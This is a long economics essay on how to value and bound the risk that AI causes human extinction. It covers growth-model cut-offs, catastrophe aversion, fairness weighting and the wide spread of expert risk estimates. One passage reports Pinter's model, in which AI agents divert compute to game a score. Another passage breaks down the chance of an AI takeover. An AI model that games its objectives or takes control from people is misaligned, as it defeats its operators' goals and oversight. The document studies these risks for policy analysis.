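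Data on saving cannot settle whether years of life can be valued one at a time. Bommier (2007) shows that a model with aversion to lifespan risk and no impatience can match all the additive model's predictions about behaviour, as long as death rates stay the same. The two models give very different answers when death rates change, as they would if AI cured ageing.

The rule g > δ·v(c) still holds for the average worker, because the measured VSL behind v(c) already includes any aversion the workers have. Problems arise when analysts apply that VSL to people of other ages.

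Bommier and Villeneuve compare two hypothetical programmes. One saves 2,000 people by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age, roughly as an air-quality alert would, so most of those saved are old. The other saves 1,000 people spread evenly across ages, as an earthquake warning might. In the additive model, people's willingness to pay for the second programme is 0.75 to 0.94 times that for the first, but with the paper's estimates of aversion it is 1.7 to 1.95 times as much. Accounting for aversion in the same way would give less weight to deaths from data-centre pollution and more to an AI catastrophe that killed people of every age.

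### Broome's default

Broome recommends adding up the wellbeing in a person's life unless someone gives a good reason not to. He considers this the most neutral formula, and health economists have long added years in this way. But he lists other views, on which an improving life is better than a declining one, the ending matters most, or a high peak is worth more than an even course. He knows of few arguments that could decide between them. He thinks there are good arguments for adding wellbeing across people, but finds similar arguments for adding it across the years of one life much less convincing.

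Bommier and Villeneuve's formula ranks lives that involve no risk in the same order as Broome's default, because U rises whenever the sum S does, but the two differ on gambles. If the badness of a risk is the badness of its outcome times its probability, as Broome holds, simple addition makes the coin toss exactly as good as the sure 40 years. Yet Bommier and Villeneuve quote Broome as writing in 1993 that such risk neutrality is "surely implausible". Anyone who agrees has the kind of reason Broome asks for before departing from his default.

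Adding up the value of the whole world date by date causes a different problem. Fondation Brocher's *Healthy, Wealthy, and Wise* (2022), a summer school programme, includes a talk in which Broome asks how this method can give any value to longer lives when birth rates are falling. With 100 million births a year and lives of 80 years, 8 billion people are alive at any time. The same is true with 50 million births a year and lives of 160 years. If everyone is equally well off, the date-by-date total is the same for both worlds, although most people would much prefer to live in the second.

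### Several catastrophes at once

Hazards are also hard to separate. Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask in *Averting Catastrophes* what a society should do when it faces several large dangers and could pay to prevent each one.

In their simplest example, people consume 1 today and, without catastrophes, would consume 1 at a later date. Two catastrophes are certain to strike before then, and each halves later consumption, so doing nothing leaves people with a quarter. Utility at each date is −1/c, where c is consumption, which corresponds to a γ of 2 without the constant ū. There is no discounting.

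If people faced only one catastrophe, they would give up 33% of their consumption at both dates to prevent it. If they faced two, they would give up 40% to prevent one of them, because the other would already have made them poor and each dollar would matter more. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% found by adding the two separate values.

Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each passes a separate test, since 40% is more than 35%.

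| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People do best to prevent one of the two hazards and let the other happen. Once they have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth 33% of what they have left but costs 35%.

Martin and Pindyck then build a full model in which catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. For each catastrophe i, let w_i be the share of consumption people would pay to prevent it and τ_i the share it would cost. With γ above 1, define

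B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−γ) − 1 and K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−γ) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that makes

(1 + sum of the B_i) / (product of the (1 + K_i))

as large as possible. Martin and Pindyck sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is already going to prevent the first catastrophe, it should prevent the second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. The more valuable the first project is, the harder it becomes for the second to qualify.

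It can even be a mistake to start with the worst danger. Suppose γ is 2 and there are three possible catastrophes. People would pay 55% of consumption to prevent the first, and preventing it costs 40%. They would pay 33% to prevent each of the others, and preventing each costs 16%. By the formula, preventing only the first is as good as a permanent 33% rise in consumption, and preventing all three is as good as a 36% rise. The best option is to prevent only the second and third, which is as good as a 40% rise.

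Small projects cause the same difficulty if there are enough of them. Suppose people face a long list of dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. They should prevent only 17 of them if γ is 2, and only nine if γ is 3.

### Catastrophes that kill

The catastrophes in that model only make people poorer. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) add deaths by treating each one as a large drop in the person's consumption. They choose the size of the drop to match a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption. When γ is 2, dying is as bad as losing seven-eighths of one's consumption. A pandemic that kills 5% of the population, about the same share as the 1918 flu, is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

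With γ at 3, people would permanently give up about 10% of consumption to end pandemics as frequent and deadly as those of the past century, and about 23% to end economic collapses. The formulas imply that they would give up about 29% to end both, which is less than the sum of the separate payments. About two-fifths of the 10% is due to the risk of economic collapses, because collapses leave people poorer when a pandemic strikes.

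These sums are sensitive to the VSL. Martin and Pindyck point out that with a multiple of seven, all American lives are valued at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times what the country will produce in 40 years. With a multiple of three, the figure for pandemics falls by about half.

The claim that people will pay more to avoid a risk of death when they also face economic danger also depends on how the model treats death. With γ at 2, the utility a person loses by dying is 7/c in Martin and Pindyck's model, so it doubles if consumption halves. In Jones's model it is 7 − 1/c, which falls from 6 to 5 if consumption falls from 1 to 1/2. Suppose people can pay a share of their consumption, both today and later, to remove a small risk of death at the later date. If they expect their later consumption to be halved, they will pay a third more in Martin and Pindyck's model and 44% less in Jones's.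 Jones's model is easier to believe here, because it is strange to suppose that people lose more by dying when they are poorer.

### AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war

The main result does not depend on that choice. Take Jones's utility function with γ at 2, and suppose that AI and an engineered pandemic each pose a separate, one-time 10% risk of killing a person. The person would give up 37.5% of consumption to remove either risk, whether or not the other is present, because the chance of surviving the other danger multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. To remove both risks, the person would give up 53% of consumption, which is less than the 75% reached by adding the two separate amounts.

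If removing each risk costs 30% of consumption, expected utility is 4.86 with neither removed, 5.01 with one removed and 4.96 with both removed. The person should again pay to remove only one risk, although removing either one would be worthwhile on its own.

This matters only for very expensive protection, such as giving up decades of growth from AI. If removing each of two risks cost 1% of consumption, people should remove both. The cheap measures that Shulman and Thornley propose therefore do not compete with one another in this way.

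AI could also raise or lower the other dangers. Martin and Pindyck note that their method can handle linked catastrophes, where preventing one makes another less likely, and "bonanzas", projects that make good events more likely. Advanced AI may be both a linked catastrophe and a bonanza. A paper quoted in the newsletter article *AI acceleration* suggests that advances in game theory could reduce the threat of nuclear war, as vaccines reduce the threat of plagues.

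Setting the other extinction risks at 0.09% a year, in line with Ord's estimates, gives these cut-offs for the one-time risk from AI in Jones's single-gamble model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth:

| What a successful AI does to the other risks | Risk cut-off |
|---|---|
| Doubles them | 0.8% |
| Leaves them unchanged | 5.0% |
| Halves them | 7.0% |
| Ends them | 9.1% |

Other dangers hardly affect the decision if AI does not change them, since the cut-off without them was 4.9%. But if AI doubles them, the increase cancels most of the benefit of 10% growth.

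The value of AI as protection also depends on what else people do to reduce the same risks. If vaccines and arms control had already halved the other risks, an AI that ended the rest would justify a 7.1% risk from AI instead of 9.1%. An analyst who credits AI with ending the whole danger, and separately credits vaccines and arms control with halving it, counts part of the benefit twice.

### When the largest gains bring the largest risks

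Forecasters often estimate separately how much AI will raise output and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Jones remarks that the two are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Multiplying an average gain by an average chance of survival is therefore misleading.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or powerful. If it is weak, consumption rises by 10% and nobody is in danger. If it is powerful, consumption rises tenfold but there is some risk that everyone dies. On average, consumption rises to 5.55 times today's level, and the risk is half what it is in the powerful case.

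| Method | Highest acceptable average risk, γ = 2 | With log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Average the consumption and the risk separately | 12.0% | 22% |
| Average the utility and the risk separately | 7.6% | 17% |
| Work out each case, then average | 7.2% | 14% |

Most of the error in the first row comes from averaging consumption, which counts later gains in full even though they add little to utility. The correlation accounts for the difference between the last two rows. The correlation matters less when γ is 2, because utility is then bounded and the powerful AI is not much better than the weak one even if all goes well.

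Working out the cases separately also shows when a planner should stop. With γ at 2, a 14% risk in the powerful case makes the average risk 7%, so a planner who has to decide now should go ahead. But the tenfold rise in consumption in the powerful case justifies a risk of only 13%, so a planner who could learn how powerful the AI is before taking the risk should use it if it is weak and give it up if it is powerful.

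## Does it matter who bears the risk, and whether the deaths come together?

Most of the calculations so far use one average person's gains and risks to represent everyone's. But people start with different incomes, and deploying AI can make some people richer while endangering others.

In Jones's models, poorer people accept more risk for the same percentage gain, because extra consumption benefits them more. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the average Jones uses, should accept a one-time risk of death of up to 3.5% for a permanent 10% rise in consumption. Someone who consumes $200,000 should accept at most 0.27%. With log utility, the limits are much closer together, at 1.8% and 1.2%.

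These figures apply only if the poorer person gets the whole 10%. If most of the gain went to the owners of AI companies, and the person on $20,000 got only 2%, their limit with γ at 2 would drop from 3.5% to 0.8%.

### When one person gains and another bears the risk

Suppose Rosa consumes $80,000 a year and Paul consumes $20,000. Both have the log utility function used earlier, u(c) = 6 + log c. A deployment raises Rosa's consumption by 10%, or $8,000 a year, and exposes Paul to a 2% risk of death. By the marginal rule, Paul would need about $2,100 a year to accept that risk. Traditional cost-benefit analysis adds up what the winners would pay and subtracts what the losers would need, so the deployment passes with a net gain of about $5,900 a year.

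If the two roles are swapped, Paul's consumption rises by 10%, or $2,000, and Rosa faces the 2% risk. She would need $10,700 a year to accept it, so the deployment fails by $8,700. The method gives Rosa's life five times the weight of Paul's, mainly because each dollar matters less to her.

The EPA avoids this by applying one VSL to everyone. If a planner values both lives at the average of the two amounts, the first deployment still passes, by $1,600, and the second still fails. The lives now count equally, but a dollar of extra consumption still counts the same for Rosa as for Paul, and a 10% rise gives her four times as many dollars.

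Samson, Schokkaert and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in cost-benefit analysis*, whose team includes Fleurbaey, weight the dollars too. They start from each person's equivalent income ŷ, the income that would be as good for them if they also had a fixed reference level of health. For small changes, each dollar that a person gains or loses then counts in proportion to

ŷ^(−a),

where a is the planner's aversion to inequality. If a is 0, all dollars count the same. If a is 1, a dollar counts four times as much for someone with a quarter of the equivalent income.

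The same weights work with a reference lifespan instead of a reference level of health. If Rosa and Paul both live to the reference age, their equivalent incomes are just their incomes. With a at 1, Paul's $2,100 loss counts as $8,500 of Rosa's money, and the deployment fails:

| Method | Rosa gains, Paul bears the risk | Paul gains, Rosa bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the dollars | +$5,900 | −$8,700 |
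| Use the same value of life for both | +$1,600 | −$4,400 |
| Weight dollars by equivalent income, a = 1 | −$500 | −$2,700 |

The first deployment passes if a is below about 0.96 and fails if it is higher. Samson and colleagues treat the choice of a as a value judgement and show their results for several values of a.

Equivalent income also reflects disadvantages that income does not. If Paul can expect to die at 70 and the reference lifespan is 80, his equivalent income is about $10,300, and a dollar to him counts as much as nearly eight dollars to Rosa.

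To apply such weights, researchers need to know what people would give up for better health. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues tried the method on a pilot survey in *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*. For a later study by Samson and colleagues, interviewers asked 3,331 people in France how much income they would have given up to spend the past year in perfect health. The researchers used the 2,413 usable answers to compare treatments for high blood pressure.

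Weights are prices for small changes, so they become unreliable for large ones, as the VSL does. A planner can instead use a social welfare function, a formula that scores a whole distribution at once. Samson and colleagues use

W = sum of ŷ^(1−a) / (1−a),

which becomes the sum of log ŷ when a is 1. The planner calculates W with and without the deployment and picks the higher score. A utilitarian planner adds up people's utilities instead. In the first deployment, Rosa's yearly utility rises by 0.095 and Paul's expected utility falls by 0.106, so the total falls. With log utility and a at 1, the two functions give the same answer. A planner who wants to favour badly off people even more can raise a, or apply a function that flattens out to each person's utility before adding.

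### Why adding up compensation goes wrong

Broome thinks economists should have abandoned the unweighted sum decades ago. One of his reasons is Tibor Scitovsky's 1941 finding that, by this measure, a change can be an improvement and undoing it can then be an improvement too.

In situation A, Rosa has $80,000 a year and a 10% risk of death, while Paul has $20,000 and no such risk. In situation B, they trade places. After a move from A to B, Paul could pay up to $43,900 a year and be no worse off than before, while Rosa would need $21,000 a year to be as well off as before. Paul's gain minus Rosa's loss is about $23,000, so B counts as better than A. But moving back from B to A gives the same sum with the roles reversed, so A also counts as better than B.

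Economists tried to repair the test by requiring that a change pass it and that the reverse change fail it. Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Supporters of the sum usually say that a positive total means the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Broome replies that this can be false because paying the compensation would change market prices, as Robin Boadway showed in 1974. He also sees no good reason to approve a change merely because compensation is possible. In the first deployment, Rosa could easily pay Paul $2,100 a year. If she doesn't, he has taken a 2% risk of death and received nothing in return.

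Broome would keep people's willingness to pay as evidence, but rescale it. He would ask what each person would pay to live a little longer in various conditions, then adjust the value of their money until the same kind of life has the same value for everyone. Between countries, this gives an exchange rate at which a rupee counts for much more than in the usual purchasing-power comparisons. A cruder version gives every healthy year of life the same value. It would make one of Paul's dollars worth five of Rosa's, and both deployments would fail.

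### Companies that profit from a risk everyone shares

Companies make most decisions about deploying AI, and they have no reason to use any of these calculations. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a system that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans. At a VSL of $10 million, that risk costs the country $3.4 billion. If the company has 10,000 owners, their share of that cost is only $100,000, so they would gain from the release even though the country would lose. The threat of lawsuits narrows this gap for ordinary accidents but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

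Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies a related gap. The catastrophe in the model destroys part of the economy's output and does not kill anyone. Firms buy computing capacity A and hand it over to AI agents. An agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score that the firm does not value, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It diverts an amount b of the capacity to raise that score, choosing b to maximise

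m·Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f is the score, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a catastrophe. The more capacity that agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely the catastrophe and the lower m.

Markets partly restrain the agents. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, so agents have a reason to divert less. A higher shared risk has the opposite effect. It makes honest work less attractive to agents because a catastrophe would cut profits but not the agents' scores.

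An investor who buys more capacity takes wages and the shared risk as given. But when all investors expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. That raises the risk of a catastrophe, which encourages more diversion. Under Pinter's conditions for a one-sector economy, investors buy too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

With two sectors, the market can also invest too little. In Pinter's example, more AI in device factories increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce. Software prices rise, and the agents in software firms do more useful work. Diversion can then fall more in software firms than it rises in the factories. So the case for limiting private investment depends on what the AI does, as well as on whether investors ignore the risk they create.

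Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic parameter values for the one-sector model. With their central values, agents divert fairly little, and the shared risk adds little to the amount they divert. These values are guesses by language models, whose pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses.

### A tenth of the people, or a one-in-ten chance of everyone

Suppose one AI system would certainly kill a random tenth of the population, and another has a 10% chance of killing everybody. In Jones's models, the two are equally bad because each person faces the same risk. Jones notes that people who see the second as worse might set stricter limits on AI.

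Those people have what economists call catastrophe aversion. They think a chance that many people die together is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that this attitude conflicts with the common wish to spread risk fairly. A companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, gives power plants as a typical case, because a small group often bears the danger while others get the benefits.

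Two people are enough to show the conflict. Suppose a planner can either let one of them die for certain, while the other is safe, or expose each of them to a separate 50% risk. A planner who wants to spread risk fairly prefers the second option. It leads to no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half the time, and two deaths a quarter of the time. If U(n) is the value the planner puts on n deaths, this preference means that

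¼·U(0) + ½·U(1) + ¼·U(2) > U(1),

which simplifies to

½·U(0) + ½·U(2) > U(1).

The planner must therefore prefer a 50% chance that both people die and a 50% chance that neither does to the certainty that exactly one dies. A catastrophe-averse planner has the opposite preference.

The proof depends on U counting only the number of deaths. A planner could also toss a coin to decide which of the two people dies, so that each faces a 50% risk and exactly one dies. Anyone who thinks this is fairer than choosing the victim in advance cares about how the risk is shared as well as how many people die. They can therefore want both fairness and protection from catastrophes.

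Broome also keeps fairness separate from harm. He agrees with the economist Peter Diamond that it is fairer to expose 10,000 people to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death than to condemn one person to die, but he thinks the expected harm is the same. He criticises Britain's National Radiological Protection Board for mixing the two in 1982, when it preferred radiation deaths to be spread across the country instead of concentrated near nuclear plants. The board's reason was that the compensation people require rises faster than the risk they face, which is unrelated to fairness.

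### Judging the final outcome

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010), Fleurbaey looks for a way to account for inequality when outcomes are uncertain. He uses an example about climate change to object to one approach, which compares people's expected utilities before the outcome is known. Suppose climate change will either ruin the tropics and benefit the far north, or do the reverse. If both are equally likely, nobody's expected utility has to fall, so by this measure there is no harm. Yet the world is certain to end up worse, because either outcome is much more unequal than the world without climate change.

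Another approach is to evaluate the final distribution of utility in each possible outcome. The usual version applies a concave function φ to each person's utility, adds up the results and takes the expected value. This makes the planner more cautious than the people are, even when they all share the same fate and no inequality can arise.

Fleurbaey's solution is to find, for each outcome, the level of utility that would be equally good if everyone had it:

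φ⁻¹(average of φ(uᵢ)),

where uᵢ is the utility of person i. The planner then takes the expected value of this level across the possible outcomes.

Take two people aged 40 who would otherwise live to 80, with a utility of 6 per year. Their lifetime utility is 480 if they survive and 240 if they die now. If φ is the square root, three risks with one expected death each have these costs:

| What happens | Fall in the expected equal level |
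|---|---|
| Exactly one of them dies | 130 |
| Each has a separate 50% risk | 125 |
| Both die or both live, with equal chances | 120 |

The shared risk is the least bad because it never leaves one person dead and the other alive. Fleurbaey shows that this ranking holds for any φ that flattens out.

Suppose a large population of such people faces a 2% risk from AI, with the same φ and log utility. For the planner to accept the risk, consumption would have to rise by 13% if they would all die together, but by 15.5% if 2% of them would die separately. A concern for equality can therefore make the planner more willing to risk extinction than to accept the same expected number of deaths from accidents.

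Fleurbaey knows that this conflicts with many people's instincts, but calls catastrophe avoidance an illusion. He thinks their real worry is that a disaster in one generation would prevent later generations from existing. In that case, he argues, the planner should count those later people directly.

His method has an awkward consequence of its own. Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on people it doesn't affect, including people who are already dead, because the outcome changes the inequality between them and the people it does affect. Fleurbaey proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a planner always approves a risk that a group's members share equally and all want to take, however well off everyone else is. If the planner also never prefers an option whose every possible outcome is worse, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, with no aversion to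 inequality in utility.

### Is each death equally bad?

Utilitarians have a simpler objection to catastrophe aversion. Broome argues that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number, so a million deaths are a million times as bad as one. On this view, catastrophe aversion leads to more deaths. Suppose a government will spend up to $20 million to prevent a death in a large disaster but only $10 million to prevent any other death. Moving $1 billion from the most expensive disaster programmes to the best unfunded ordinary ones would save 100 lives instead of 50.

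Surveys have not settled how common catastrophe aversion is. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a reply to Keeney, reports that most people surveyed showed it. But Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed research from psychology and economics and found more evidence against it than for it.

There is an evolutionary reason to treat shared risks differently. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, compare two populations with the same average survival rate. In one, each individual survives or dies independently. In the other, everyone in a generation survives or dies together, depending on a single draw, so this population is certain to die out eventually.

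Milder shared risks also slow growth. Suppose each adult has 1.4 offspring and three-quarters of them survive, so the population grows by 5% per generation. Now suppose all the offspring survive in good generations and half survive in bad ones, with equal chances. The average survival rate is still 75%, but one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98. In the long run, the population shrinks by about 1% per generation.

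Robson and Samuelson use this effect to explain why people are so impatient. Death rates among hunter-gatherers suggest that evolution should have made people discount the future at 1% to 4% a year, but some studies find rates of 12% to 20%. In their model, droughts and epidemics that endanger everyone at once favour higher discount rates.

This may help explain the instinct against shared risks, although it doesn't show that the instinct is right. The expected population is the same whether the risks are shared or separate, but with shared risks nearly all of it comes from a few very lucky histories in which the population grows enormous. Someone who maximises expected welfare would accept relying on those histories, but someone who cares about what will probably happen would not. The difference between shared and separate risks matters most when a society repeats a gamble. If people build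 100 AI systems in turn, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, there is a 63% chance that nobody survives. If each system instead killed a random 1% of people, births could replace them.

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, connect catastrophe aversion to the weight that planners give to later generations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out after the present generation. A planner who is neutral about catastrophes gives the next generation's welfare a weight of 0.9, compared with 1 for the present one, because it might never exist. A planner with catastrophe aversion cares more about improving the histories that end early. If extra welfare counts three times as much in those, the next generation's relative weight is

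0.9 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 0.75.

This planner would discount the future faster without considering later people any less important.

### People not yet born

After a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, the survivors can still have children. This is the most common reason for thinking a 10% chance of extinction is worse, but it depends on whether the population recovers. In Jones's second model, births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of the population makes every later generation a tenth smaller. A 10% chance of extinction reduces later generations by the same amount on average, so the two are equally bad in this model, even though it counts future people.

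If future people count, a 10% chance of extinction is far worse than the death of a tenth of the living followed by a quick return to the old population size. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, with 40 years left on average, and 100 million more are born each year and live for 80 years. If other dangers have a 0.09% chance of ending humanity in any year, it will last another 1,100 years on average. Extinction now would take 320 billion years of life from the living and prevent about 8,900 billion more, so counting future people makes the loss 29 times as large. A 10% chance of extinction would therefore mean an average loss of about 920 billion years of life, compared with 32 billion if a tenth of the living died and the population recovered.

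The acceptable risk need not be 29 times lower, because future people also gain if AI makes people richer for good. In Jones's first model, the size of the population multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out. Counting future people lowers the cut-off when they would have become rich without the risk. This is why Jones's cut-offs for a singularity are lower at lower discount rates if AI doesn't also lengthen lives.

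The clearest case is a choice between launching an AI now and waiting until it is safe. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10%, and a ten-year wait would remove all the risk. Launching now brings the gain forward by ten years, and nearly all the benefit goes to people already alive. With log utility and no discounting, those people should accept a risk of up to 1 in 250 if they consider only themselves. A planner who counts future people equally would accept only about 1 in 7,000.

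Counting future people also changes how much society should spend on safety. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter by Klement, reports that adding one future generation to Jones's 2025 model raises the best spending on a 1% risk to 29.5% of GDP a year. This figure is uncorrected and corresponds to the 5% given earlier. The model leaves out all later generations.

Climate economists face the same question. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, examine the trade-off between consumption today and the existence of later generations. *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, from the Paris School of Economics, describes a model in which a planner chooses between letting emissions keep rising and limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C. The more the planner values a large population over time, the stricter the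 policy. With the strongest preference for population, the planner almost always chooses the 2°C limit, even when the risk of catastrophe is low. Caring more about equality between generations has a less simple effect, and at first it makes the planner do less to limit emissions.

Some people think that only those who already exist should count, as Bostrom assumes in his calculations about superintelligence. On this view, extinction harms the people who die, but not those who would have been born later. A 10% chance of extinction is then about as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, and the limit for launching ten years early goes back up to 0.4%. Others judge the world by the average quality of all the lives ever lived, so they think preventing future lives is bad only if those lives would have been better than the average so far.

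A planner who is unsure about these views can take a position between them. For example, giving each year of a future person's life a tenth of the weight of a year of a living person's life would lower the limit for an early launch from 0.4% to about 0.1%.

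## What if nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe?

A cut-off is useful only if someone can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of about 10,000. Growiec and Prettner list figures ranging from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone).

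### The spread of estimates

The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and released in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18%. About half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites, the same question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about one in ten of those contacted for the newer survey replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

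Some of those insiders have given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

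The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. Past accuracy does not show which kind of forecaster to believe. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts from an earlier exercise did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

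Language models agree with one another much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the survey question. The median was 10%, and 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same text.

The cut-offs from the growth models fall in the middle of the range of people's estimates. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, Jones's cut-off is 4.9%, so at least half of the surveyed researchers would reject the AI based on their own estimates. If the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the cut-off would be 29%, and at most about a quarter of them would reject it.

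These comparisons are rough because the survey asks a different question. A cut-off applies to the risk people would take by going ahead, but a survey answer also reflects the chance that nobody builds such an AI or that people keep control of it. Growiec and Prettner break the total down as

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·(p₃ + (1 − p₃)·p₄),

where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human survival from the start, and p₄ the chance that good goals later go wrong and cannot be corrected. They stress that their numbers for the four parts are only illustrations. Three of their examples have similar totals but very different prospects:

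| Example | Takeover | Doom | Takeover that goes well | Risk of doom if AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four chances are 50% | 25% | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Takeover is unlikely but dangerous | 30% | 20% | 11% | 65% |
| Takeover is likely but mostly safe | 80% | 15% | 65% | 19% |

In their model, growth explodes only after a takeover, so a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover should compare the last column with the cut-offs. A survey answer of "about 20%" could correspond to 65% or 75% in that column.

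In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% within a decade a reasonable figure, but even he says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But if a government cares about expected welfare and lets the deployment go ahead, it is acting as if the risk were below the cut-off, even if it refuses to name a number.

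Under expected utility theory, a planner should average the conflicting estimates, because expected utility is proportional to the chance of survival. A planner who gives equal weight to the concerned group's estimate of 20% and the other estimate of 0.12% should act as if the risk were about 10%. With a cut-off of 4.9%, the planner should reject the AI if they give the 20% estimate a weight of more than 24%. A planner who trusts all the surveyed researchers equally should use their mean estimate of 18% rather than their median of 10%.

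### When the average has no finite value

Averaging can fail if the possible losses are large enough. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), with a result known as the dismal theorem.

Let x be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, so that consumption after a disaster is e^(−x) times today's. If x follows a bell curve and we know how wide the curve is, the chance of a fall of more than five standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have to estimate the width from about ten observations, the curve might be wider than our estimate. Allowing for that turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, and the chance of so large a fall rises to about 1 in 3,700. This distribution has a fat tail, which means that for large x its density shrinks only in proportion to a power of x, such as x^(−11).

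Marginal utility is c^(−γ), or e^(γx), which grows exponentially with x as consumption approaches zero. To find the expected marginal utility, we multiply the two and add up over all values of x. With γ at 2, the product e^(2x)·x^(−11) is about 0.005 when x is 10 and about 1,150 when x is 20, and it keeps growing, so the sum is infinite. More data raise the power of x, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

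If expected marginal utility is infinite, people would give up almost everything today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption after the disaster. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of utility is also infinite.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year now, an x of 10 means living on less than $2 a year. Jones's models avoid the problem by giving death a utility of zero. Dying then loses only 6 units of utility for each year of life at today's consumption, however little anyone knows about the probability.

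The same utility function gives implausible results if a disaster leaves people alive but very poor. With u(c) = 7 − 1/c, a year at a thousandth of today's consumption, or $40, has a utility of −993. A 1% chance of that and a 99% chance of today's life gives an average of about −4. Death has a utility of zero, so a planner who took the function literally would prefer certain extinction to a 1% chance of mass starvation. The obvious fix is to treat people whose consumption falls below what they need to survive as dead.

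Weitzman made a similar repair by putting a floor under consumption and choosing its level to match a number like the VSL. That number, λ, is the utility lost by falling to the floor, measured in years of today's consumption per year of life. With γ at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or one seventh if λ is 6. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on λ. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to the floor and consumption otherwise stays the same, then, ignoring discounting, an extra future dollar guaranteed whether or not this happens is worth $1.05 today if λ is 6, about $11 if λ is 100, and about $1,000 if λ is 1,000. Weitzman thought that the right λ for the end of civilisation could be far larger than wage studies imply, and that nobody knows what it is.

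William Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem needs special assumptions about both the tail of the probability distribution and the utility function. A society with these preferences would spend any amount to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit, and no society does that. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can learn about a slow disaster and change course. This helps with warming but may not help with an AI that kills everyone at once.

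Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the debate gives the tail too much importance. If marginal utility has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify paying more to avert catastrophe than a fat-tailed one can. For example, if γ is 2, a 10% chance of losing half of consumption lowers expected utility by 0.1, while a one-in-a-million chance of death lowers it by 0.000006.

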